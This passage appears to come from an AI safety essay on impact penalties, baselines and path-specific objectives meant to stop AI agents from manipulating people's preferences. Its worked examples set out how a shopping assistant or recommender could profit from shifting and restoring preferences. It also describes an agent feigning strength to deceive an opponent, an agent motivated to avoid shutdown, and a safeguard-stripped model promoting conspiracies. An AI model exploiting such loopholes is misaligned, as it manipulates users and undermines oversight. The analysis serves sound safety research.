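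The reference policy's own faults also go unpenalized when the assistant copies them. If a shop used its pushiest salesperson as the reference, the assistant could push customers just as hard without penalty.

### Ten weeks under the stepwise baseline

Under the stepwise baseline, again with a weight of 10, the shopping assistant loses 20 points when it raises the customer's liking by 2. In week two, the customer's liking would be the same if the assistant had skipped its latest action, so the deviation is zero. It stays zero as long as the assistant leaves the shift in place. Steering the customer back in week ten would be a new 2-point change, so the assistant would lose another 20 points.

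- Leaving the customer alone earns 0.
- Shifting the customer and leaving them shifted earns 30 − 20 = 10.
- Shifting the customer and restoring them in week ten earns 27 − 40 − 1 = −14.

Reversal is now the worst of the three plans. But lasting manipulation, which lost 170 points under a running charge with initial inaction, now makes a profit. It does so whenever

Tg > βm

If g is 3 and m is 2, the weight must exceed 15 to deter a lasting shift over ten weeks, and 30 to deter one over twenty. The assistant is in the same position as one that faces a penalty on the end state and cannot steer the customer back.

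The difference between the baselines is larger when gains repeat. If the customer decides every other week whether to place a 30-point order, the assistant can carry out five short manipulations worth 45 points in total under the running charge with initial inaction. Under the stepwise baseline, it shifts the customer once, collects all five orders and keeps 150 − 20 = 130 points. Only a penalty weight above 75 would deter it.

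These figures assume that the shift lasts by itself. If it instead halves each week unless the assistant flatters the customer again, each repeat makes a difference of 1 point and incurs a penalty of 10. Holding the shift for ten weeks then brings a total penalty of 20 + 90 = 110, which leaves the assistant with a net loss of 80. So the stepwise baseline deters manipulation well when it has to be repeated, but poorly when its effect lasts by itself, and the lasting kind is probably more harmful.

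A stepwise baseline also makes the choice of deviation measure more important. Under Carroll and colleagues' engagement-based distance, a recommender that turns a user's tastes by 60 degrees in one step, and shows items to match, causes a deviation of 0.5. If it makes the same turn in twelve steps of 5 degrees, the stepwise deviations add up to less than 0.05.

### What the forecast counts

Designers usually combine the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent drops it from a high building.

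Whether a forecast also makes the penalty for a lasting preference shift large depends on how the designers turn the forecast into a number. Turner's version compares the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, where each step's weight is γ times the previous one and the weights add up to 1. A 2-point gap that lasts forever therefore averages 2 points, and the penalty is still 20. Duration matters only because brief shifts receive smaller penalties. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for a shift that vanished after a week would be 0.2.

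If the designers instead add up the forecast gap over all remaining weeks, the assistant loses 200 points as soon as it shifts the customer's preferences.

| Use of the forecast | Charge in week one | Shift and stay | Shift and restore | Weight needed to deter a lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single later step or weighted average | 20 | 10 | −14 | 15 over ten weeks, 30 over twenty |
| Sum over the remaining weeks | 200 | −170 | −194 | 1.5 over any period |

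The sum therefore deters lasting manipulation without bringing back the incentive to reverse changes, but it leaves a gap near the end of the period. In week ten the forecast covers only one week, so the assistant can shift the customer's preferences, collect 30 points for a signature and lose only 20. The designers can close this gap by extending the forecast past the end of the period.

### The tutor under the stepwise baseline

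For the Italian tutor, the designers now have to apply the penalty during the lessons, since that is when the student's liking changes. At a weight of 2, and without summing the forecast, the tutor loses 2 points once for the 1-point rise. If it leaves the interest alone, it ends with 48, even if the student goes on liking Italian for years. If it discourages the student after the exam, it loses another 2 points to the penalty and 3 to the effort, and ends with 43.

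The stepwise baseline does much less to stop the tutor from cancelling the interest in advance. Tedious drill takes 3 points of effort and keeps the student's liking unchanged, so the tutor ends with 47 points. The tutor has to mix the drill into the lessons, because a separate session the next day would count as a change of its own. At a penalty weight of 2, inspiring lessons are better than lessons with drill by one point. Above 3, lessons with drill are better, and a weight of 3 would hardly affect the shopping assistant. At a weight of 10, inspiring lessons leave the tutor with 40 points, compared with 47 for lessons with drill.

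A tutor that could not make its lessons dull would stop teaching if the penalty weight were above 50. But in the shopping example, the weight must be above 50 to deter a lasting shift in preferences once the period is longer than 33 weeks.

Summing the forecast allows a low weight, but it again penalizes the student's lasting interest heavily. At a weight of 2, inspiring lessons incur a 40-point penalty at once and leave the tutor with 10 points, compared with 47 for dull ones. Discouraging the student later would only lower the tutor's score further, so the tutor puts all its effort into preventing the interest from arising.

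### Effects already under way

In Krakovna's red-light example, as with the open door, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. Braking for the pedestrian would probably even add to the penalty, because it departs from the default, in which the car keeps its speed. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

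Preferences, too, can keep changing after the initial influence. Suppose a coaching app stirs up a rivalry to get a runner training, and the rivalry is forecast to grow into an obsession 4 points above the baseline. With a weight of 2 and the forecast averaged, the app incurs a penalty of about 8 points when it starts the rivalry. A month later it could calm the runner with a few messages, but these would count as a further change and could add another 8 points. Under initial inaction, the same messages would lower the penalty.

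A commenter on Vika's post asked whether the designers could compare each outcome with the present state, in which the pedestrian is still alive. Turner liked the idea but replied that it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off. The agent is on now and able to stay on, so being shut down would count as a large change.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* criticizes the forecast instead. In an inaction rollout, the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so the forecast leaves out whatever the agent plans to do next. The paper suggests that the forecast could follow the agent's actual policy. The penalty would then not count an obsession that the coach planned to prevent by calming the runner.

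The shopping assistant would get the same reduction in its penalty, however, if it intended to steer its customer back. Suppose the designers sum the forecast and the assistant plans to restore the customer after one week. The penalty for the shift is 20, because the forecast now shows the shift ending a week later. The penalty for steering the customer back is also 20, because the assistant would otherwise have done it the following week. An order worth 50 points then leaves a net gain of 50 − 40 − 1 = 9 points. With an inaction rollout, the penalty for a shift in week one would be 200, so the plan would lose points.

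The stepwise baseline also discourages an agent from repairing old damage. If the assistant changed the customer's preferences before the designers introduced any penalty, it would lose 20 points for restoring them, even if the customer asked it to.

### An agent that ties its own hands

Another objection, from Stuart Armstrong's comment on the same post, is that the stepwise baseline makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. Such an agent would give up something now to restrict its later actions, even though its later self would prefer not to be restricted. An outsider could exploit this by selling the agent restrictions that do it no good.

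In Armstrong's example, a robot earns its reward at a blue button. The penalty depends on how each move changes the robot's ability to reach a red button, which it does not intend to press. The direct path to the blue button passes close to the red one, so taking it incurs a large penalty, and a detour takes far longer. Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next thirty or more turns, which it was never going to do anyway. It cannot reach the red button without going south, so for that time its position hardly affects how soon it could get there. The robot is penalized once for the block, then takes the direct path without further penalty.

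The problem comes from deviation measures, such as attainable utility, that depend on what the agent could achieve if it tried, rather than from the stepwise baseline. The same trick also works with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. It does not work against a plain distance between what a person wants and what they would otherwise have wanted, because that distance does not depend on the agent's abilities.

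It would matter to designers who penalized an assistant for becoming more able to persuade someone. Learning what a customer fears would normally make the assistant more persuasive, so it would be penalized. But if the assistant first blocked itself from mentioning those fears for a year, it could learn about them with little penalty and use them when the block ended.

### Resetting at each reward, or looking only ahead

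Restarting the baseline at each reward removes the tutor's incentive to discourage the student after the exam. Once the student has passed and the tutor has its 50 points, the baseline is a student who likes Italian, so discouraging them would add 2 points a week to the penalty. But Krakovna notes that the designers still need a forecast at the reset to catch delayed effects. If they sum that forecast over twenty weeks, the student's interest in Italian adds 40 points to the penalty on the day of the exam, and the tutor can avoid this by discouraging the student the week before.

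The baseline can also reset before the agent should undo a change it made. In the door example, the agent can shut the door long before it collects its reward at the store, so it still has a reason to shut it. But suppose the tutor makes the student anxious about failing so that they will study. The anxiety is useful until the exam, so the tutor should relieve it afterwards. By then the baseline includes the anxiety, and relieving it would count as a deviation.

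When an agent manipulates a person to get a reward, receiving that reward resets the baseline. When the customer signs the 30-point contract, the assistant loses 20 points for that week, and the customer's shifted preferences then become the baseline. The assistant keeps 10 points, before any penalty for the forecast, and would lose 20 a week if it steered the customer back. If rewards arrive every week, the baseline resets every week, and the totals are the same as under the stepwise baseline. Krakovna proposed the reset only for tasks with rare rewards and no small intermediate rewards.

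The future inaction baseline has a similar timing problem. Suppose the designers start a new window every five weeks and penalize each week of deviation within it. Shifting the customer in week one incurs a penalty of 100 points, but waiting until week five reduces it to 20. From week six, the shift incurs no penalty because the customer would remain shifted if the assistant stopped acting. Over twenty weeks, the assistant gains 16 × 3 − 20 = 28 points by waiting until week five. It can also complete a quick reversal within one window and keep 9 points from a 30-point signature, as it would under the initial inaction baseline.

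Naiff and Goel note that planning over a window amounts to using an initial inaction baseline that starts now and lasts as long as the window. They think this may be a good compromise, because the agent would still shut the door behind it but would not undo changes from long ago. A longer window catches more delayed effects but gives the agent more reason to undo its work.

### What inaction means to someone who relies on an assistant

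Every baseline in the table except the starting state and the reference policy depends on some notion of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash at the next bend. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too.

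The stepwise baseline can also penalize an assistant for steadying people who rely on it. Suppose someone talks to a companion app every evening, and their need for reassurance is 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. If the app fell silent tonight, that need would jump to 7. A steadying reply that keeps it at 4 therefore deviates from the baseline by 3 and receives a penalty of 30 points at a weight of 10, while a reply that unsettles the person and leaves them at 7 receives no penalty. The more the person depends on the app, the further their need would rise if it fell silent, and the more harm a reply could do without being penalized.

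There is experimental evidence that withdrawing a service changes people. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 US election, in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarization and increased their reported well-being. If the designers of such a service used withdrawal as their baseline, its users' greater interest in news and greater polarization would both count as deviations. Leaving a service after years of use is also different from never having joined it.

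The initial inaction baseline avoids the abrupt silence, but it can be just as unclear. Lindner and his co-authors point out that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing is dangerous from the first moment. If an app takes over from a counsellor halfway through a course of therapy, "the app never acted" could mean that the therapy stopped or that the counsellor carried on.

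Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe, so that the agent is not penalized for harm it did not cause. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy. Krakovna's reasoning works well for an agent that has never been switched on, but less well for the companion app, because the app's past conversations are part of the reason its silence would hurt the user.

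Designers could use a milder baseline than silence. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, which for the companion app might mean short, plain replies. If these would leave the person's need for reassurance at 4.5, the steadying reply is penalised 5 points and the unsettling one 25, so the penalties are at least in the right order. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to the human. Similarly, a companion app's baseline could be a version that always referred the person to a friend or counsellor. Lindner et al. mention safe policies written by experts, but warn that these take time and are not always feasible. Any influence these reference policies have on a person is exempt from the penalty.

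### The missing baseline

In 2021, Lindner and his co-authors concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and called for a new baseline that would allow desirable offsetting and prevent the rest. No later work appears to have supplied one. Naiff and Goel's window distinguishes changes by how recent they are, so it does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the starting-state and inaction baselines and adopts the stepwise one. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline as an open research question. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, still describes the field's usual baseline as a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

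Comparing the six baselines suggests why a new one is hard to find. Each gives an agent a reason for repair exactly when it gives a reason for cancelling. Suppose the tutor's lessons raise both the student's liking for Italian and their dread of exams by 1 point. Under any of the six, if the tutor gains by removing the dread, it gains just as much by removing the liking. The designers could separate the two by raising the baseline only for the liking, but they would first have to know which change the student wanted to keep.

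## Removing the reason to influence preferences at all

Under any baseline, an agent under a penalty can still gain from changing what people want, and the designers rely on the penalty to outweigh that gain. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the gain instead. Their agent receives no penalty for causing a preference shift and no reward from it, so it has no reason to manipulate a customer and steer them back, or to put a student off Italian. It also has no reason to repair a shift it caused by accident.

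### Subtle, manipulable and stable

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "delicate state", a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. State is subtle if designers would find it hard to write a reward for it. They may have no defensible way to rank the alternatives, as with political views, or the law may forbid rewarding an agent for influencing it, as with a share price. State is manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. There is some evidence that people's beliefs are manipulable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice.

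The method also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically even when influences pull them in many directions.

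### Tracing the incentive

Researchers can find out whether an agent gains from influencing something by drawing a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks the agent's decisions and rewards. In a recommender's diagram, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another runs from those opinions to clicks, which are the reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the agent's total reward, and let X_d be the value that some variable X would take if the agent made decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision d such that

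E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

This incentive means that the agent's expected reward would be different if X responded to another decision while everything else stayed the same. The researchers prove that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the reward through X. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's opinions.

The definition leaves out side effects. If every optimal policy changes someone's opinions but the change doesn't affect the agent's reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over those opinions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this with intention, proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path from its decision to its reward runs through that outcome.

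### Scoring an action by forecast preferences

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. Koen Holtman illustrated this in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A website suggests five posts in turn, and the reader leaves as soon as a suggestion does not appeal. The reader clicks on a cat post 50 per cent of the time and on a panda post 40 per cent of the time, but reading one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat suggestions yield an average of about 0.97 clicks and five panda suggestions yield 2, so an ordinary recommender suggests pandas.

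To build the path-specific objective, the designers pick a default action, such as suggesting a cat post, and forecast the preferences that would follow from it. Here the reader's interest in pandas would stay at 40 per cent. They then score the recommender's actual choice as if the reader had those forecast preferences throughout. Five panda suggestions now score 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66, so the recommender chooses cats.

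Let a be the action, ā the default action, and Z(a) the preferences that follow from a. An ordinary agent maximizes E[U(a, Z(a))], while an agent with a path-specific objective maximizes E[U(a, Z(ā))]. Because Z(ā) does not depend on a, the second agent cannot raise its score by choosing an action that changes preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to forecast the preferences:

- With a reference policy, the designers simulate how preferences would develop if a trusted policy were in charge, much as they would for the natural-shift baseline.
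- With a rule for natural change, they assume a pattern, for example that people's favourite topics gradually become more popular with them.
- With frozen preferences, they assume that preferences stay as they are.

They consider the reference policy the most principled choice and the other two useful approximations when designers cannot simulate the whole system. Whichever method the designers use, the forecast must not depend on the agent's action, because that dependence would restore the path the designers are trying to cut.

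The frozen version comes from Everitt and colleagues, who suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, fixed model of the user's preferences. Freezing only the preferences used to score outcomes can still leave a reason to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first cares only about serving dishes, but who comes to enjoy a task more by doing it. If the designers score outcomes by the player's initial preferences, the robot has a reason to stop the player from ever handling an onion, because a player who came to enjoy handling onions would serve fewer dishes. A path-specific objective removes this reason by also using the forecast preferences to predict the player's behaviour. The robot then predicts that the player will keep behaving like someone who prefers serving dishes, whatever the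 robot does.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts and the agent gets 1 point. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points itself but clears the path.

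An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and takes the short path for 10 points. If the designers subtracted 11 points for barging, this plan would score −1. That penalty would be enough to prevent barging in this small world, but the method is meant for cases where designers cannot specify the right penalty.

The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and freezes it at each decision. When it considers barging, it computes its later rewards as if the person were still on the path. The short path remains blocked in that calculation, so the agent takes the long one and gets 1 point.

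Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time. It sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. Because the person is then in the river, the agent deliberately takes the short path and collects 10 points. It averages 1.43 points, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. The researchers regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes in the world without causing them on purpose.

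Suppose the agent could also pull the person out of the river. It would have no reason to, because the rescue would delay it and earn it no reward.

### Reversal, cancelling and repair

The shopping assistant and the Italian tutor behave differently under this objective. The table compares this objective with a running charge under the initial inaction baseline, using the earlier weights of 10 for the assistant and 2 for the tutor. The assistant can get the 30-point signature only while the customer's liking for the brand is raised.

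| Plan | Running charge | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaves the customer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant shifts the customer, gets the signature and restores them | 9 | −1 |
| Tutor leaves the student's interest alone | 10 | 50 |
| Tutor discourages the student after one charged week | 45 | 47 |
| Tutor adds tedious drill to the lessons | 47 | 47 |

The path-specific score is calculated as if the customer's liking stays at its forecast level, so the assistant expects no signature from a brief shift and would lose 1 point for the effort of steering the customer back. The designers don't have to know the largest gain that such a shift could bring, because they don't need a penalty large enough to exceed it. The tutor keeps its 50 points by leaving the student's new interest alone, and avoids losing 3 points for effort. The objective also removes the incentive to prevent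 the interest from arising, an incentive that remained under all six baselines.

However, shifting the customer's preferences and leaving them shifted scores 0, the same as not shifting them, so the objective makes the assistant indifferent to the shift rather than opposed to it. The assistant won't hide cheaper products if doing so takes any effort or loses any sales, but it will if hiding them saves effort.

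If the customer's liking has already risen, the result depends on when the designers freeze it. If they use the customer's current preferences at each decision, the assistant can offer the contract immediately and collect 30 points, just as the other agent takes the short path once the person is in the river. This holds whether the shift came from a friend's advice or from the assistant's own mistake. The assistant doesn't steer the customer back, because doing so would lose it 1 point.

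If the designers instead score the assistant by the preferences the customer had at the start, it doesn't exploit the shift, but it doesn't respond to welcome changes either. It may even reverse a change without any incentive to. For example, an AI scored by Bob's initial belief in conspiracy theories may turn him back into a believer by continuing to show him what he used to enjoy.

Designers could restore the assistant's reason to repair preference shifts by adding a small weekly penalty on shifts in the customer's actual preferences and keeping the path-specific score for everything else. The penalty would not have to outweigh any gain from manipulation, so its weight could be as low as 0.1. If the assistant accidentally caused a 2-point shift, it would lose 0.2 points a week, and steering the customer back would raise its total score if more than five weeks remained. Sales lost because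 of the repair would not count against it, because those sales depend on the customer's preferences.

At the same weight, the student's interest in Italian would reduce the tutor's score by only 0.1 points a week. Discouraging the student takes 3 points of effort, so the tutor would gain from it only if more than thirty weeks remained. With these numbers, the tutor makes the repair and leaves the student's interest alone, but only because the repair takes less effort and the unwanted shift is larger. If discouraging the student took half a point of effort, the tutor would do it whenever more than five weeks remained.

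### Drift without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article and runs for 2,000 steps. Neural networks choose which type of article to show each user and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best.

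Without correction, the recommenders gradually attract predictable users and make those users' tastes even more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommenders to build loyalty by giving good service. To compare recommenders, the researchers scored them as if preferences had followed one of the three forecasts.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three forecasts reduced the drift in users' preferences. The reference policy, which recommended at random, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the rate at which loyalty changed were about the same as without the correction, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

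Preferences still drifted even when the recommender chose at random. In this simulation, seeing any topic makes users like it more, so every recommender changes their tastes. An accurate recommender causes faster drift than a random one because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive to change preferences therefore doesn't make the system safe if serving users well changes them anyway.

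Real users may be similarly unstable. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when the recommendations are random. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content a user currently finds most interesting also radicalizes them. The recommender would show it to get immediate clicks, and would radicalize the user without gaining anything from the change. They list such side effects as a subject for further research and note that stability is much harder to prove than to disprove.

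One response is to restrict what the agent can do. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that complex goal-directed systems will always pursue some instrumental goals, and that designers should manage this partly by limiting the available actions. For a recommender, that could mean removing radicalizing posts from the catalogue. Holtman makes the related point that if all the remaining posts change the user's opinions, the recommender will change them however the designers compute its score.

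### Separating a preference from everything else

The objective also assumes that designers can change a preference in their calculations while leaving the rest of the world as it is. Armstrong and Gorman use a mobile game that sells weapons to show how this assumption can fail. A longsword and an expensive, flashy mace are equally good. The game can match a new player against a stronger opponent who uses either weapon. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it and want to buy it, but also teaches the player how to fight with a mace.

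Suppose the designers treat the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate but not the player's knowledge of the game. To score a match against the mace, the AI has to predict what the player would buy with the new knowledge and the old ranking. It has never seen that combination, because knowledge and ranking always change together. One rule that fits all its data is that players buy the weapon they rank highest, which predicts that this player will buy the cheaper longsword. Another is that players buy the weapon they have learned to use, which predicts the mace. If the AI learns the second rule, the path-specific objective doesn't stop it from matching new players against the mace.

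Tom Everitt replied that the definition was meant to capture an agent's instrumental goals and that side effects could remain. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. The designers could treat knowledge as delicate too, but Holtman points out that the more variables they treat this way, the less useful the agent becomes. At the extreme, it would be no more useful than choosing opponents at random.

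The shopping assistant could have the same problem. Flattering reviews may raise both the customer's liking for a brand and their familiarity with it. If the assistant predicts sales from familiarity, it still has a reason to show the reviews. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that an AI system may not internally separate preferences, beliefs and its own behaviour the way people do, which would make the diagram hard to draw.

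### Estimating what never happened

Even with a correct diagram, the designers need to know what would happen if the agent took one action but the person had the preferences that a different action would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects extend beyond a single step, experiments cannot determine this without further assumptions. A simulator can predict the outcome, but the prediction is only as good as the simulator's model of people.

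A frozen preference model looks easier to build, but if designers train it on ordinary browsing records, its predictions will reflect the effect of earlier posts on people's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests learning from users who each see only one post. Holtman agrees that this would work but warns that it would leave much less data, so the recommendations might be much worse.

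*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises the further difficulty that if designers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will also change the model's predictions. Suppose a shop retrains its model every month. If an assistant makes customers fonder of an expensive brand in March, April's model will predict more sales of that brand. The assistant gains nothing from this while it is scored with March's model, but it may gain if its training covers several months.

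Designers can also bring the incentive back by how they choose between systems. Krueger and his co-authors describe how an incentive can be present in an environment but hidden from the learning algorithm, and how a second process that compares the results can reveal it. Suppose a company trains twenty recommenders with path-specific objectives and keeps the one with the most real clicks each month. Some will happen to make users' tastes more predictable, and the company will tend to keep those. To prevent this, Farquhar and colleagues used the forecast preferences when scoring recommenders to choose which to copy.

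*MONA* (2025) removes the agent's incentive to influence later events without separating preferences from the rest of the world. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each step and from an overseer's approval, which can take longer-term consequences into account. *MONA* uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to prove that the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the current step's state and rewards, but not over later ones. The agent therefore has no reason to shift a customer's preferences this week to make a sale next week. An overseer could also approve of steering those preferences back after an accidental shift, which would give the agent a reason to repair the shift that a path-specific objective does not provide.

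However, the agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's approval. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* makes the same point about training schemes in which an AI helper advises the person who gives feedback, since the agent's behaviour can still affect that feedback through the person's preferences. An agent that looks only one step ahead can also miss later harm. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), a recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, even though clickbait leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied later.

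### Help that works by changing people

An agent that gets no credit for effects that come through a person's preferences has no reason to change those preferences, even when doing so would help the person. Suppose that inspiring lessons take the Italian tutor 1 extra point of effort and raise the student's chance of passing from 70 to 90 per cent, solely because they make the student like Italian and so practise more. If a pass is worth 50 points, the lessons bring a net gain of 9 points. The path-specific objective leaves out the benefit because it comes through the student's liking for Italian, so the tutor scores the lessons at −1 and gives dull ones. The problem is worse for a stop-smoking programme, because its whole purpose is to reduce a craving and the objective gives it no credit for that.

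*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports this limitation in two small games. In the first, an agent could be strong or weak, and its opponent wanted to attack only if it was weak. An ordinary agent learned to defend its position even when weak, so that it looked strong. An agent with a path-specific objective, which ignored its influence on the opponent's decision, learned to retreat honestly when weak. In the second game, the agent knew which of three numbers was correct, and another player had to bet on one. The agent could earn points only by influencing the bet, so when its objective ignored that influence, it learned nothing.

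The researchers compared this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the method needed a safe policy to start from, and its check examined every possible situation, which would probably be impractical outside such small games. It also depended on a definition of deception, and a shield for preferences would need a similar definition of unacceptable influence.

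Ashton and Franklin make the same objection to this method as to the 2022 penalty. They write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" for telling welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly note that scoring outcomes by natural preferences means giving up on helping people improve on the preferences they would have had anyway. The assistant that pushed Derek into poetry would still do so under a path-specific objective, because it would be scored on how well being a poet fits the ambition he started with.

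If the school exempted the student's interest in Italian from the delicate state, the tutor would give the inspiring lessons but would again have an incentive to use flattery.

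## Whether restoring a preference restores the person

When the agent in the vase experiment put the vase back on the belt, no trace of the rescue remained, because a vase in that gridworld has only a position and a state of repair. Penalties on preference change represent a person in much the same way, as a level of liking that an agent can move away from a baseline and back. But people also have memories, habits, beliefs and trust, and steering a preference back may leave all of these changed.

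### One variable out of many

In their 2022 model of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences, u, as one component of an internal state, z, which contains everything needed to predict the user's long-term behaviour. They do not model the rest of z. Two users can therefore have the same preferences today and add the same amount to the penalty, but want different things next month.

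Suppose the shopping assistant has raised a customer's liking for the expensive brand from the baseline of 5 to 7, and its reviews have also convinced the customer that cheaper products are badly made. In week ten it steers the liking back to 5 by showing critical reviews of the expensive brand. The customer now thinks less of that brand but still distrusts the cheap ones. Let b be the strength of that distrust, which starts at 2 points, and suppose that the customer's liking then moves halfway towards 5 + b each week:

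uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + ½(5 + bₜ − uₜ)

| Weeks after the restoration | Liking if the distrust lasts | Liking if the distrust fades by a tenth each week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 5.87 |

A penalty on the end state in week ten is zero in both cases. If the distrust lasts, the full shift in preference has returned ten weeks later. If the designers kept applying the penalty after week ten, the assistant would have a reason to correct the customer's view of cheaper products too, because otherwise it would have to keep steering the customer back.

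A longer charging period does not help with changes that matter only when someone tries to influence the customer again. Under the running charge, an assistant that needed two weeks to build up a 2-point shift and two weeks to remove it lost 11 points on a 30-point signature. Suppose the customer's liking returns to the baseline every time, but the first episode leaves them more trusting and easier to manipulate, perhaps because the critical reviews at the end looked like candour. The assistant can now shift the customer in one week and restore them in the next, so a second signature earns it 9 points. After a third, it is 7 points ahead overall.

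### Debriefed but not restored

Psychologists have a practical interest in whether such restoration works, because some of their experiments deceive people. They usually try to remedy this with a debriefing, in which the experimenter explains what was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested debriefing in two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and received scores unrelated to their answers. The experimenters then told them that the scores were random. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. Observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing showed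 the same persistence.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the finding to beliefs about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The successful firefighter had chosen risky answers on a questionnaire in some students' case studies and cautious answers in others'. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern, and two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made it up. All the students estimated how much more often successful firefighters choose the risky answer than unsuccessful ones. A control group that had seen no pattern put the difference at 25.5 percentage points.

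| Pattern in the case studies | Estimate without debriefing | Estimate after debriefing | Distance from control without debriefing | Distance from control after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers succeed | 51.8 | 36.0 | 26.3 | 10.5 |
| Cautious people succeed | −14.2 | −1.3 | 39.7 | 26.8 |

The control group is the inaction baseline. Measured against it, debriefing removed 60 per cent of the shift in one direction and only about a third in the other. Anderson and colleagues attribute part of the persistence to people's own explanations. Once someone has worked out why bold people make good firefighters, the reasoning no longer depends on the case studies that prompted it. Their second experiment, which compared students who did and did not write an explanation, supported this account.

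Something similar can happen with political attitudes. PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* reports that Thomas Strandberg of Lund University and colleagues gave people false feedback about their earlier answers, and the resulting changes lasted. The researchers were interested in the reasons people invent for views they never expressed.

The experiments of 1975 and 1980 measured beliefs, so they bear most directly on preferences that rest on beliefs. A customer who wants the expensive brand because reviews made cheaper products seem badly made could still want it after learning that the reviews were fake, particularly if they have explained to themselves or others why it is worth the money. The experiments are less informative about a taste acquired just by eating the same biscuits every day, because that taste doesn't rest on a false claim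 that a debriefing could withdraw.

### A correction that goes past the baseline

Misinformation can still affect people's reasoning after a correction, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". Corrections can also do more than cancel the original influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants and a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

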